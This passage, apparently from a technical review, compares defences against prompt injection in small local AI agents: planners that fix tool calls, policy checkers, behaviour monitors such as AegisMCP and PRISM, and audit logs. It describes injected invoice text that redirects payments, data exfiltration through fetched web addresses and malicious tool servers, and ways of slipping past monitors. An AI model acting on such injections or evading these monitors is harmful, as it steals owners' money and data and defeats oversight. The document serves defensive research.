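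A check protects only the calls that pass through it. In tests with two agent programs, Kodathala found that the model could perform a sensitive action with the program's built-in tools without contacting the gateway. An owner who adds such a check also has to disable every tool that bypasses it.

Fixed rules can't account for what the user wants from each request. Sending an email is correct if the user asked the agent to update Alice, but it may be a leak if the user only asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule that allows the update won't stop the leak. The rules therefore have to change with the request, and something has to translate it from ordinary language into conditions that code can test.

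### Having the model write the rules

In CaMeL, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, a language model decides which actions the agent may take by writing a program, policy or plan that code enforces exactly as written. Xu and colleagues call this a security artifact. The model writes at least the first version before reading any untrusted data, so an injection can't influence that version.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the model write a program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and applies data-flow policies that CaMeL's developers wrote by hand. A separate "quarantined" model handles untrusted text. In the invoice example, the program would open the file, have the quarantined model extract the invoice number, and pay the account the user typed. The added line could corrupt the extracted number, but it couldn't add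 a payment to the program.

Progent uses a policy, which is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under certain conditions. Here the policy might allow a payment only if the recipient is A-1001 and the amount is 40. Code blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error so the agent can try something else.

An agent often learns during a task that it needs another tool, so Progent lets the model propose a new policy after a tool result. This could give an injection a way in. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the old policy allows and *A*(*P*′) the set that the new one allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when:

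*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A new policy passes without approval if it allows nothing that the old one didn't. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the two policies. Restricting chat messages to Alice would pass, while adding permission to send email would need approval. The owner can review each expansion or set Progent to approve or refuse them all.

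With GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% even when it approved every expansion of its policy. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

In *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model draws up a graph of tool calls, with arrows showing which calls depend on the results of others. It marks any argument whose value isn't available yet as "unknown". Code then follows the graph. The agent may add read-only calls, but not write calls.

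The model fills in the unknown arguments after reading the data, so an attacker whose goal requires the same tool as the user's task can try to change them. IPIGuard counters this by prompting the model to put any instruction it finds in the data into a separate decoy tool call, which the harness only pretends to run. Against GPT-4o-mini, the standard attack succeeded 4.77% of the time without the decoy and 0.64% with it. This part of the defence depends on the model following the prompt.

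In *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes an expected sequence of tool calls and a checklist for their arguments. If the agent departs from the sequence, read-only calls can go ahead, but a model has to check whether a write call fits the user's intent. Another model call looks for conflicting instructions in each tool result, and code removes them.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of each part with GPT-4o-mini:

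| Version of DRIFT | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan and checklist | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| With a model judging departures | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| With conflicting instructions removed as well | 57.3% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks, but it also stopped a third of the tasks that the agent could otherwise complete. Letting a model approve changes to the plan recovered most of those tasks, but more attacks succeeded. Progent and IPIGuard have the same problem, because a plan made before the agent reads the data can't account for everything in it.

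### When a small model writes them

These systems' developers tested them mainly on large hosted models. Xu and colleagues ran all four, along with their own CapLite, on the 15 open-weight models described earlier, 13 of them small. Each model did every job that a defence assigns to a model, including writing the artifact. They tested each defence in 13,935 attacked runs, 929 per model.

| Defence | What the model writes | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
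|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | Policy | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | Graph of calls | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | Sequence and checklist | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | Program | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | Plan that code checks | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

The artifacts in Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT determine what the code allows, so they can fail open, meaning that a mistake by the model can permit an action that should be blocked. If the model writes a policy that allows payments of 40 euros to any recipient, the code will allow a payment to B-2002. Attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models with Progent, 13 with IPIGuard and 11 with DRIFT.

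Policies can also be too strict. Depending on the model, Progent's policies blocked 25% to 77% of the write calls that agents attempted under attack. Some of those calls served the attacker, but benign utility fell by nearly 16 percentage points, so the policies must also have blocked legitimate work.

On Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded more often with two of the defences than with none. The attacker succeeded 33 times with no defence, 38 with Progent and 71 with IPIGuard. IPIGuard used 243,400 tokens per task, compared with 49,100 for the undefended agent, which suggests that the agent made many more calls and had more chances to go wrong.

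CaMeL fails closed because the program it generates determines what runs. Developers set the security policies, so a badly written program can't loosen them. If the program has a syntax error, the interpreter runs nothing and the user's task fails. Of the 20 successful attacks, 17 were on a single model, LFM2.5-2.6B.

On eight models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program, and on Granite 4.2 8B the figure was 68%. The model can try to repair a program up to ten times, which helps to explain CaMeL's high token count. One run with Qwen3-1.7B used 30 model calls without executing any tools.

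Inactivity on four models lowers DRIFT's average attack success rate. No attacks succeeded on those models, but DRIFT completed only 4.7% to 9.5% of the attacked tasks. On the other 11 models, 2.1% of attacks succeeded. Inactivity also lowers DRIFT's token count. On Gemma-4-12B, where it completed more than half of the tasks, DRIFT used 31,300 tokens per task, compared with 19,400 for the undefended agent.

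A larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem. With Progent, the attack success rate rose with model size, from 3.0% to 14.2% in the Qwen3 family and from 0% to 12.7% in Gemma-4. The rate also rose for undefended agents. Larger Gemma-4 models did produce working CaMeL programs more often, with the share of runs lacking one falling from 22.9% to 3.3%. Across all 15 models, Xu and colleagues found no significant link between general ability and any type of artifact failure, but with so few models, a correlation weaker than about 0.5 would not have been significant.

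These defences were more effective in their developers' own tests. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent prevented 97% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 71% in the small-model study. The corresponding figures are 98% and 81% for IPIGuard, and 96% and 91% for DRIFT. The models and benchmark versions differed, and Xu and colleagues don't state how their version of Progent handled requests to expand the policy. Refusing all such requests might have prevented some of the 676 attacks.

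An owner could also have a larger hosted model write the artifact. An and colleagues found that a stronger planner improved IPIGuard's results considerably with little extra overhead. The planner needs only the request and the tool descriptions, so the mailbox could stay on the device. However, the device would have to be online and send the request to the hosted model.

### How CapLite authorises a call

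CapLite still uses the small model to plan and to read, but code decides whether each call may run. It works as follows:

1. **Classify the tools.** Code looks at the verbs that begin each tool's name and description. Verbs such as "get" and "search" indicate a tool that only reads, and verbs such as "send" and "pay" indicate one that writes. The agent can't use a tool that fits neither group.
2. **Classify the arguments.** In a write tool, every argument counts as an "authority" argument unless its description marks it as free text, a date or time, or a choice from a fixed list. Authority arguments include recipients, accounts, amounts and file identifiers. A web address counts as one even in a read-only tool, because fetching an address can send data to whoever controls it.
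3. **Fix the write calls.** The model sees only the request and the tool descriptions. It lists up to ten calls, copying values from the request and leaving placeholders for the rest. From then on, nothing can add, remove or reorder a write call.
4. **Read.** The model makes up to ten read-only calls and can adapt them to what it finds.
5. **Fill the placeholders.** Code extracts possible values from the tool results. For an authority argument, it keeps only those that also appear in the request. The model picks one by its label, or answers "none" or "ask", but can't write a value of its own. It does write free text, such as the body of an email.
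6. **Check each write call.** Code compares every authority argument with the values in the request and runs the call only if they match exactly. A refusal stops all the remaining write calls.
7. **Report.** The model writes an answer for the user.

The list of values from the request includes numbers, email addresses, web addresses, account numbers and every phrase of up to eight tokens. Code ignores differences in capital letters and spacing but doesn't accept partial matches. For example, if the user mentions 100 euros, the agent can't pay 1 euro or 10.

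Xu and colleagues call the resulting guarantee write integrity. Even if the model treats everything in the injection as true, the injected text can't add a write call or give one a recipient, amount, object or destination that the user didn't state or confirm.

The first two steps depend on tools with accurate names. The rules classified all 74 AgentDojo tools correctly, but they could misclassify a badly documented tool. If a tool's name and description both began with "check" but it also deleted old files, CapLite would treat it as read-only.

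### Paying the invoice

In the example, CapLite classifies the payment tool as a write tool, with the recipient and amount as authority arguments and the message as free text. The model plans two calls from the request, one to read the invoice and one to pay 40 euros to A-1001 with a placeholder for the message.

The agent then reads the invoice, including the added line about B-2002. Even if that line misleads the model, the payment call is already fixed, with A-1001 as its recipient, and the agent can make only read-only calls at this stage. The model writes "Invoice 5512" as the message. Code finds both A-1001 and 40 in the request, and the payment goes to the right account.

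The attacker can still influence the message. The added line might cause the model to copy in a wrong invoice number, or something private from another file. The message would go only to the recipient the user chose, which limits the harm. The model might also write in its final answer that the supplier has changed banks, and the user might then pay B-2002 by hand.

Now suppose the user writes only "pay the 40 euros on this invoice", so the account number appears only in the invoice. The model leaves a placeholder for the recipient. Code finds B-2002 in the file, but that value isn't in the request, so CapLite has no acceptable candidate and asks the user to confirm. It would do the same with a genuine invoice, because the request contains nothing that would tell a real account number from a forged one. If the user confirms B-2002 without checking, the attacker gets the money.

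The exact match also shows only that a value appears in the request, not that it belongs in a particular argument. A user might name two suppliers and ask the agent to pay whichever one sent the invoice. Both accounts would pass the check, and an injection could influence which one the model picks.

### Which parts provide the protection

Xu and colleagues removed or changed one part of CapLite at a time and tested each version on eight models.

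| Version | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Successful attacks out of 7,432 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete CapLite | 25.6% | 26.1% | 0 |
| No exact match with the request | 31.2% | 29.6% | 106 |
| Model may add write calls after reading | 27.7% | 27.0% | 53 |
| Model may write values for placeholders | 23.6% | 24.5% | 0 |
| No separate reporting step | 12.5% | 11.0% | 0 |

Security depends on both the exact match and the fixed write calls. Without the exact match, attacks succeeded on all eight models. When the model could add write calls after reading, an attack could succeed if it used values already in the request, such as a colleague's address. Choosing from a list of candidates slightly improves utility but isn't necessary for security, because the final check catches bad values.

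With the write calls fixed but no check on where a recipient came from, the attack success rate was only 1.4%, compared with 16.9% for undefended agents on the same models. Most of AgentDojo's attacker goals need a write call that the user's task doesn't include, and a plan fixed before reading blocks those calls by itself.

Xu and colleagues also tested four of the defences against their injection that only asks the agent to fetch the attacker's web address. In one example, the injection told the agent to include the text of a private page in the address, which would send the attacker that text. The attack succeeded in 69 of 168 runs with IPIGuard, 21 with Progent and none with CaMeL or CapLite. An and colleagues consider read-only calls safe and describe visits to an attacker's website as lacking real-world impact. This is reasonable for opening a file, but not for a request that can carry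 private data off the device.

### What the security costs

CapLite's utility under attack is 21 percentage points below the undefended agent's, and most of the loss comes from planning. In 43% of its failed benign tasks, the model's plan omitted write calls or got them wrong, and usually it had none. In another 38%, the agent failed even though nothing blocked it. Requests for confirmation were the main cause of only 8% of the failures, although the test counted every such request as a failure because nobody was there to answer. A better planner would recover more tasks than a looser check.

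Results vary widely between models, so averages are a poor basis for choosing a defence. Each cell below shows utility under attack, then the number of successful attacks out of 929.

| Defence | Granite 4.2 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0%, 296 | 84.4%, 114 | 63.4%, 357 |
| Progent | 40.1%, 26 | 72.6%, 74 | 64.3%, 118 |
| IPIGuard | 37.5%, 13 | 36.4%, 6 | 67.5%, 38 |
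| DRIFT | 4.7%, 0 | 73.6%, 12 | 57.1%, 28 |
| CaMeL | 7.3%, 0 | 36.5%, 0 | 55.5%, 0 |
| CapLite | 28.6%, 0 | 33.2%, 0 | 42.0%, 0 |

On Gemma-4-12B, CaMeL looks better than CapLite because it completed 13.5 percentage points more of the attacked tasks, and no attack succeeded against either defence. Gemma usually writes working programs for CaMeL, and these can repeat a step for each record or choose between actions, which a CapLite plan can't do. On Granite, CaMeL is nearly useless, and CapLite is the only defence that stopped every attack while still completing a fair share of the tasks.

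On Qwen3.5-9B, DRIFT completed more than twice as many tasks under attack as CapLite, but let 12 attacks succeed, a rate of 1.3%. Many owners might accept that rate for calendar entries but not for bank transfers. An owner could put strict checks on payments and looser ones on less harmful tools, although none of these studies tested such a combination.

CapLite used 39% fewer tokens than the undefended agent, which would save about a minute per task at the speed the Raspberry Pi processes input. It used fewer tokens partly because it did less, executing a write call in only about a quarter of attacked runs.

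CapLite also had the highest utility per token among the enforcement defences, a comparison that excludes AgentDojo's tool filter. On the eight models that ran both, the filter's completion rate on attacked tasks was five percentage points higher than CapLite's, and it used about a third fewer tokens. However, the filter let through 226 attacks, while CapLite let through none.

Context-dependent tasks remain difficult for all these defences. If a user asks an agent to pay every bill on a to-do list, the agent has to learn from the list how many payments to make and to whom. An and colleagues argue that users should avoid such requests, because when an agent is allowed to act on outside text, an injection is very hard to distinguish from the task. The advice is sensible for security, but it rules out much of the work people want an assistant to do.

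AgentDojo contains few tasks of this kind, so its results may overstate how well strict defences work. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, around such tasks and found that many defences had looked effective on earlier tests because they suppressed what the agent read. Li and colleagues tested CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, another benchmark with open-ended tasks, and found that it completed none of them. Nobody has yet reported results for CapLite on either benchmark, but it would probably do badly because its plans can't branch or repeat steps.

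### Tracking where each value came from

Code can track the provenance, or origin, of each argument instead of matching the request. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach and introduces a system called PACT. According to Xu and colleagues, PACT gives each argument a role and tracks where its value came from. In the invoice example, the file is a good source for the invoice number but a bad one for the recipient, so a single verdict on the file or the whole call would be wrong for one of them.

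Checking provenance could also avoid some confirmations. If a user writes "pay my landlord", an exact match fails because the request contains no account number. A provenance rule could accept an account number that comes from a list of payees only the owner can edit.

Such a rule has to establish who created a record as well as what it contains. In one test, Xu and colleagues let CapLite accept the identifier of any record whose description matched the user's words, such as a file with the right name. When they planted records with matching descriptions, the attack succeeded in 23 of 103 runs, compared with none of 104 with exact matching.

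PACT also uses a model to resolve unclear roles and help determine provenance, so a small model's mistakes could still affect the security decision. PACT and the other recent systems that tie arguments to the request target large hosted models, and CapLite's evaluation did not include small ones.

### Attackers who know the rules

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that defences outside the model still lack tests against adaptive attacks. They ran such a test on Progent and, according to Xu and colleagues, concluded that model-written policies are hard to verify. Xu and colleagues' own results support this conclusion, since an ordinary fixed attack was enough to expose hundreds of faulty policies.

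Li and colleagues tested DRIFT against two adaptive attacks, which raised its attack success rate only from 1.4% to about 2%. But both attacks targeted the step that removes hostile instructions, not the model that judges departures from the plan. The agent also ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the test provides little evidence of how easily an attacker could mislead a small model in the same role.

CapLite has less for an adaptive attack to exploit, because no wording of an injection can change the result of an exact comparison. The attacks that CapLite's developers designed against it all failed, and their separate check of the agents' logs found no call that broke the rules. An attacker who knew the design would probably turn to what the rules leave open:

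- **Dates and times.** An injection could move a meeting or delay a payment, because CapLite doesn't require these values to match the request.
- **Free text.** An injection could change the content of an email that the user asked the agent to send.
- **The final answer.** When a hotel review told agents to include a certain sentence in their answer, Gemma-4-12B repeated it with Progent, IPIGuard and CapLite, just as it did with no defence.
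- **The owner.** A convincing forged invoice could lead to a confirmation request that the owner approves.

The evidence for CapLite comes from one benchmark and one research team, which ran each configuration once and adapted the competing systems itself. No independent group has yet replicated the results. Write integrity follows from the design if the code is correct and the tool descriptions are accurate, so it depends less on replication than the utility figures do. The utility figures come from 97 simulated tasks and could be quite different on an owner's own mail and files.

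## Can an attack be noticed from what the agent does?

A hijacked agent often does something unusual, such as writing to an unfamiliar address or sending two messages when the user asked for one. A monitor that watches tool calls can catch these signs even when the hostile text got past every detector that scanned it. But much of the evidence appears only in the harmful call or after it, so a monitor can be useful for explaining attacks and still prevent few of them.

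### Signs in the tool calls

Some attacks consist of tool calls that are each acceptable alone. An agent may have good reasons to read a settings file or post to a website, but posting to an unfamiliar site straight after reading the file could be data theft. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore uses recorded runs, instead of a live agent, to test rules that cover a whole sequence of calls. Such a rule might forbid messages to outside addresses once the agent has read a password.

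New destinations are another sign of an attack. The detector in *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) uses the user's contact list as well as the logged calls, because forwarding a document can be routine or harmful depending on who receives it. It has fewer than two million trained parameters, plus a ready-made sentence encoder, and reached an F1 of 0.983 at recognising compromised runs. However, the runs were synthetic, and a simple lookup of the identities in them classifies 86% correctly, so the score may partly reflect how the data was made.

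Detectors can also track how data flows between tool calls. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) links two calls when words from one call's result reappear in the arguments of a later one. The paper also compares detectors that read the arguments and results with detectors that saw only metadata (tool names, result lengths and a fingerprint of the arguments). Detectors using metadata alone had an AUC of about 0.64, not far above chance, while those that read the content scored above 0.89.

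### AegisMCP, a monitor for the home

In *AegisMCP*, Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for smart homes in which an agent controls locks, cameras and appliances. The agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for listing and calling tools. A proxy between the agent and the tools records every call and every installation of a new tool server (a program that offers tools). A second component records the destination, port and size of outgoing connections. By default, neither component stores the content of the calls or connections.

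AegisMCP turns these events into a graph every ten seconds. The nodes include the agent, its tools, the household devices and outside addresses, and each edge is an event between two nodes. Suppose an agent reads a configuration file, summarises it, writes a log entry and posts the summary to a new website. The graph has four edges from the agent to tools and one from the last tool to the website. AegisMCP also summarises each session, for example by the length of its chain of calls and how close the calls are to an installation.

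The graph model first trains on harmless activity by predicting edges that have been hidden from it, which teaches it which connections are usual. It then trains on a small set of sessions labelled as attacks or harmless. Without the first stage, average precision (a measure of how well the detector ranks attacks above harmless sessions) fell by more than 20 percentage points.

The final score is a weighted sum of five signals:

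score = *w*₁*s*(edge) + *w*₂*s*(session) + *w*₃*s*(new) + *w*₄*s*(attributes) + *w*₅*s*(structure)

- The edge signal is the graph model's score for a single connection.
- The session signal covers long chains, branches, rare paths and recent installations.
- The novelty signal is 1 if no connection of the same type has occurred within a set time, and 0 otherwise.
- The attribute signal covers details such as the destination, port and number of bytes.
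- The structure signal reflects how many connections each end of the edge has.

Two thresholds sort alarms into "observe" and "high". A few patterns raise the severity directly, such as unlocking a door at night or contacting a new domain after installing a tool server.

### How well it detects attacks, and how fast

Zhan and colleagues compared AegisMCP with other detectors, setting each threshold on separate data to give at most 2% false positives.

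| Detector | AUC | Attack sessions caught | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AegisMCP | 0.985 | 55.7% | 0.072 |
| Network traffic only | 0.975 | 12.7% | 0 |
| Order of tool calls | 0.944 | 22.8% | 0.036 |
| Another graph model (R-GCN) | 0.828 | 32.9% | 0 |

AegisMCP's AUC is barely higher than the traffic detector's, but at a usable threshold it catches more than four times as many attacks, though it still misses 44% of them. Its reported false alarm rate is equivalent to about 12 a week, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% limit. The simulated household produced tens of thousands of sessions over one or two days. Even if there were only 9,000 harmless sessions in 48 hours, a 2% rate would mean almost four false alarms an hour, about 50 times the reported figure. The actual rate in the test may have been far below 2%, but an owner shouldn't rely on getting only 12 a week.

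The test machine was a mini PC with a four-core Intel N150 processor and 16 GB of memory. The model takes up 187 KB and scored 95% of the graphs within 0.69 milliseconds each. Average processor load was about 32%, and the processor drew about 23 watts during scoring, compared with under 9 watts for the Raspberry Pi 5 running a language model in Liao and colleagues' test. Zhan and colleagues give no memory figure for the rest of the software, which includes a database. The machine also ran home-automation software but apparently no language model, so the test doesn't show how well AegisMCP would run on the same device as a local agent.

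AegisMCP raises an alarm roughly 2 to 12 seconds after the event that caused it, plus processing time, because it groups events into ten-second windows and then waits two seconds for late ones. An action such as opening a door would be complete by then. The paper describes alerts as "sub-second", but that can apply only to the work after each window closes.

### Attacks made from templates

Zhan and colleagues used MasterMCP, a framework for testing MCP security, to run the attacks from templates. In one family of attacks, the agent reads private data and sends it out through a chain of ordinary tools. In the other, it installs a malicious tool server and uses it repeatedly. The templates vary the delays and destinations and add harmless filler steps. By default, attacks made up 10% of the sessions, probably far more than a real household would face. The home had 19 simulated devices and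 one real camera with a siren.

Most of the labels came from simple rules, with spot checks by hand. One rule matched an installation followed by a call to the new server. AegisMCP uses the same pattern as a signal, so the test partly measures how well AegisMCP reproduces the rules used to label attacks.

The training and test sessions were also different but could come from the same templates. In Zavrak's experiments, the metadata detector's AUC rose from 0.640 to 0.898 when the training and test sets shared tasks. But when Zhan and colleagues held out some combinations of tool and provider, average precision dropped only modestly, which is some evidence that AegisMCP learned more than its templates.

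Whether metadata is enough depends on the attack. AegisMCP's test attacks contact new addresses or add new servers, which a monitor can detect without reading any content. Most of Zavrak's attacks changed the arguments and results of calls that the agent would have made anyway. For a mail assistant, forwarding a security code to a stranger may use the same tool and mail server as forwarding a recipe to a friend. AegisMCP would probably detect little difference unless it also recorded the recipient.

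Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also spread the steps over several windows or use a route that bypasses MCP.

### Which call could a monitor have stopped?

A preventive signal is available before the harmful call runs, while a forensic signal appears only when the harm occurs or afterwards, so it helps an investigation but can't undo the call. In an example from *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a user asks an agent to summarise research notes and email the report to a supervisor, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the stored notes.

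| Call | Evidence before the call runs | What the harness could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the notes | The task requires the call, and the agent hasn't read the instruction yet | Only record it |
| 2. Send the report to the supervisor | The user named this address | Allow and record it |
| 3. Send a report to the attacker | The user didn't name this address, and the requested report has already gone | Hold or refuse it |

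The first call looks the same as it would on a normal day. A text detector could examine the notes that call returns, but a behaviour monitor has nothing to act on until the third call. A monitor that checks calls only after they run can record the theft but not stop it.

Wang and Zhang measured "objective drift", or how much the wording of each step differed from that of the task description. With GPT-4o-mini, attacked and clean runs were indistinguishable until the third step. A classifier using drift and other features had an AUC of 0.853 in ordinary cross-validation, partly because it could recognise which model had produced a run. On attack types absent from its training data, its AUC was between 0.39 and 0.57, which is about chance.

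They conclude that drift is a forensic signal. The harness holds the third call briefly before running it, so code could calculate the drift in time to refuse it. But the drift score fails on unfamiliar attacks, which makes it a poor reason to refuse a call. The unknown recipient is a much better reason.

GPT-4o-mini typically made the harmful call one step after reading the injected instruction, which leaves little time for a slow check. DeepSeek sometimes finished the user's task first and followed the instruction up to 12 steps later, so a few normal steps don't rule out a later attack. Counting messages is an extra check that takes little compute. Compromised GPT-4o-mini runs sent an average of 1.26 reports, compared with 0.57 in clean runs. These were hosted models, and small ones may behave differently.

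*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a method that checks each tool call before it runs. Once per task, a language model turns the request and the list of tools into a graph of expected calls. Code then compares each call with the graph in a median of 5.7 microseconds. A reasoning model reviews the calls that remain flagged without seeing any tool results, so text injected into those results can't reach it directly. The security results come only from replayed runs because no attack succeeded against the undefended agent in a live pilot. On a small device, the graph could suffer from the planning errors that weakened DRIFT and IPIGuard.

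A late alarm can still prevent some harm if the attack continues. AegisMCP might raise the alarm too late to stop the first call to a malicious server, but the harness could disable that server before the next call.

### Adding up weak signals

*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for OpenClaw, software that connects a personal agent to its messages and tools. PRISM adds checks at ten points, including when a message arrives, before and after each tool call, and before a reply goes out. Suspicious events add to a risk score that expires over time. As the score rises, PRISM first adds a warning to the agent's prompt, then blocks risky tools, and then prevents the agent from starting other agents.

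Li calls the results preliminary. They come from 80 handwritten cases, 47 of which follow an interaction through several checkpoints. On those 47, PRISM's basic checks stopped 20 of 26 attacks and wrongly flagged 7 of 21 harmless cases. When a local Qwen3-8B model also read suspicious tool results, PRISM stopped 24 attacks and wrongly flagged 5 harmless cases. The other 33 cases tested tool permissions, and fixed rules handled all of them correctly.

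The model used as the second reader is slow. PRISM finished 95% of cases within 0.6 milliseconds without it and within 12.5 seconds with it, though most cases never reached the model and remained fast. If the model fails to respond, PRISM raises the risk score by a limited amount, so it becomes more cautious when the device is overloaded.

### Listening to the hardware

AegisMCP and PRISM depend on software that an attacker could disable after taking full control of the machine. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares its name with another agent-security system, avoids this by measuring radio emissions instead. A computer's processor and memory emit weak signals that change with the work they do. Two software-defined radios, placed about 2 cm from the computer, record these signals. A classifier then labels each half-second of the recording as background, normal activity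 or attack.

On 11,800 laptop recordings, ClawGuard caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1.16% of normal recordings. With 20-second recordings, an agent working an hour a day would trigger about two false alarms daily. But one of the two radio frequencies had partly picked up changes in the processor's speed setting. After choosing better frequencies and collecting new data, Gan and colleagues detected 90.3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 30% of background recordings.

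The ClawGuard paper also reports a test on a Raspberry Pi, but with only 155 recordings across 22 kinds of attack. It treats this as a stress test and warns that accuracy can drop sharply between recording sessions. The results therefore don't establish that ClawGuard works on small boards.

The monitor is a poor fit for a home. The equipment costs about $1,500 and produces about 50 GB of data a day even after reduction. Each installation needs its own calibration and may need recalibrating for a different device or day. The full design also compares the activity with a trusted copy of the agent's plan, which has to reach the monitor through a separate secure channel. Gan and colleagues have not yet tested that comparison at scale.

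An attacker could evade ClawGuard by acting in very short bursts or by making the work resemble a normal task. In the research-notes example, the two emails would probably produce almost the same emissions, because only the recipient and some of the text differ. ClawGuard is better suited to detecting a different kind of program on a valuable machine whose own records may be false.

### When nobody is watching the alarms

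Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that developers should expect some attacks to succeed and monitor the whole application for them. For prompt injection, the warning signs include tool results that contain commands where there should be data, and sudden changes to retrieved documents. The argument is sound, but this is a position paper with no experiments. Its approach is modelled on corporate security, whereas a home device has to select its response without a security team.

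When an alarm goes off, the harness should by default block any pending call that can't be undone, such as a payment to an unknown account. Stopping the whole agent at every alarm would be too disruptive, since even AegisMCP's reported false-alarm rate would interrupt about 12 harmless sessions a week. It would also let anyone disable the assistant by sending emails that trigger alarms. When the harness does stop an agent in a smart home, it should leave ordinary safety functions running, such as a valve that closes when a pipe leaks.

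Asking the owner to approve a tool call works best when the question is specific. "Send this report to exfil@attacker.com?" is easier to judge than a warning about unusual activity. Code should build the question from the call, because a hijacked model could describe it misleadingly. If nobody answers, the harness should not send the call.

Read-only mode is a good compromise when the alarm is serious but doesn't concern one particular call. The agent can still finish a summary, although an injection may have distorted it. The harness also has to block requests to new web addresses, because these requests can leak data. An expiring risk score like PRISM's is risky here, because the hostile text may stay in the agent's context after the score drops. It would be safer to keep the restriction until the agent restarts with a clean context.

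Storing the alarm without interrupting the agent suits weak signals such as drift. If the harmful call has already run, the device should also notify the owner, who may still have time to cancel a payment or change a password. None of these studies compared the four responses in real homes, so choosing the best combination for a household is still a matter of judgement.

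## What should a small agent record, and what can it afford to keep?

An alarm that the harness stores for later helps only if the log also includes what the agent read and did at the time. The most useful log for a small agent keeps the full arguments of every tool call that can change something or send data out, along with the text the agent read beforehand. A complete transcript of 200 tasks a day takes about 5 GB a year, and structured records of the tool calls take less than a tenth of that. Privacy is a harder problem than storage, because a log detailed enough for investigating an attack also contains the owner's mail and files.

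### One field for each question

Someone investigating the stolen security code in the earlier mailbox example would want to know what text entered the context, what the agent proposed, what the harness checked, what ran, what changed and who approved it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) defines a log entry with a short header and eight fields that cover these questions. The table shows a complete entry, invented for the invoice example, in which the agent correctly pays 40 euros to account A-1001.

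| Question | Field | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Which entry is this? | Header | Entry 2 of task 118; 4 March 2026, 10:02:14; tool "pay"; written by the home harness; fingerprints of this entry's contents and of entry 1 |
| What did the agent propose? | Intent | Pay 40 euros to A-1001 with the message "Invoice 5512" |
| What did the harness check? | Policy evaluation | Recipient and amount match the request; allowed under rule set 3 |
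| Who approved it? | Human approval | Nobody; the rules required no confirmation |
| What ran? | Execution | Pay 40 euros to A-1001 with the message "Invoice 5512" |
| What changed? | Effects | The bank accepted payment 7781 |
| What had the agent read? | Context provenance | The file invoice.txt and its fingerprint; result of entry 1; live account, not a test |
| Which software ran? | Code provenance | Fingerprints of the harness and the payment tool |
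| Did another agent ask for this? | Delegation provenance | No |

Intent and execution are the same here, but they differ when code blocks a call. If the agent tried to pay B-2002 and the harness stopped it, the entry would contain an intent and a refusal but no execution. A log of only completed actions would omit the attempt, and the owner wouldn't learn that the invoice was hostile.

In the context field, the harness can record which tool results were in the context, but not which of them the model acted on. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning, partly because the companies that host models may forbid customers to log it. That concern doesn't apply to an open model on the owner's device, though the reasoning can repeat private data.

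The approval field should contain both the question the person saw and their answer. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a company's agent emails a document to an outside press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface, but the server that issues permissions has no record of issuing one for that email. The confirmation shows only that the interface logged a click under the user's account. A home agent usually has no such server, so its harness should at least log the exact recipient and content the owner confirmed.

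Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic logs and looked for the check that had evaluated a harmful action. A keyword search of a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the policy field returned only that one. The researchers wrote both the failures and the searches, so a real investigation would probably produce less clear-cut results.

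### Recording what came in

The eight fields describe actions, but an injection arrives as text. In their position paper on threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues list what to record about that text. For a retrieved document, this includes its address or identifier, author, age and a fingerprint of the passage the agent read. For a tool result, it includes the data types and the length of each field, because a long sentence in a field meant for "yes" or "no" is suspicious. They also suggest recording where the text appears in the prompt, since a model may be more likely to follow instructions near the end.

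The log should keep the text as it was before any cleaning. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the raw text with a version in standard characters, because a large difference can reveal hidden or disguised characters. A harness that saves only the cleaned version loses this evidence. If a detector such as PromptArmor removes an injection, the harness should log the deleted words, because they are the best evidence of the attack.

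Each run's log also needs to identify the model used. Zhao asks for identifiers of the model and its tool descriptions, so that an auditor can check whether the running agent matches its documentation. On a small device, the log should also include the model's compression level, because a compressed model may resist injections less well. These details rarely change, so the harness can store them once and refer to them in later entries.

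### What a minimal log leaves out

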